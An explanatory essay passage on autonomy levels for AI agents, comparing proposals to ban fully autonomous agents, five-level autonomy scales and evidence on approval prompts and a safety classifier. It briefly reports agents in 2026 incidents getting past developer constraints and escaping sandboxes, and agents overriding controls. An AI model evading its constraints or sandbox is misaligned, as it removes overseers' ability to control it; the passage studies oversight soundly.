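*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the risks to people grow as they give up more control to an agent. An inaccurate model that only answers questions gives wrong answers, but one that also chooses tools may choose the wrong tool, and its errors can build on each other over many steps. An agent that can write and run any code might also override the controls people have put on it. The paper therefore favours semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

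The paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The dinner agent does not meet this definition because people have decided which tools it can use. Coding agents are harder to classify. They constantly write and run new code, which matches the short description of full autonomy in the paper's table of levels, but many do so inside a sandbox or with restricted permissions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. The proposal would therefore ban few of the agents people use today under the strict definition, but it would ban some of the most popular ones under the looser description in the table.

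The incidents of summer 2026 strengthen the case for caution, since agents got past constraints that their developers had set. An agent that can escape its sandbox isn't semi-autonomous in any useful sense. But the case for caution also depends on human control working reasonably well, and a person who approves almost every prompt provides little control.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a choice for the developer, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult the user before every action. Their five levels describe the user's role:

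| Level | User's role | How the dinner might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the change and asks for help with particular steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent compares menus while the user phones a restaurant, and the user can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for preferences, such as whether nine is too late |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only before specified risky steps, such as paying a fee |
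| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything while the user monitors it |

Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses these five levels to assess risk, traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work.

Feng and colleagues also suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's level. But the level describes a design, and people may not use the agent as its designers intended. For example, a user in the approver role who never reads the prompts is in effect an observer. One task can also involve several levels, as when an agent searches for restaurants alone but asks before cancelling a table. Users may also find the levels hard to apply. When Wu and colleagues tried out a question based on them, participants found the options difficult to interpret, and the researchers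 replaced it with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

Anthropic, which develops AI agents, argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Anthropic also opposes rules that would make people approve every action, arguing that this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

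The evidence about approval prompts supports that last point fairly well. The productivity figures are weaker evidence, since Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded, the models may have improved over those months, and the most enthusiastic users may have been the first to adopt auto mode. Anthropic also earns money when people use its agents more, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

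Longer runs could also cancel out the benefit of a better check. In Anthropic's experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, about one-eighth as many. If an agent working unattended attempted more than eight times as many dangerous commands, more would get through than when people did the checking.
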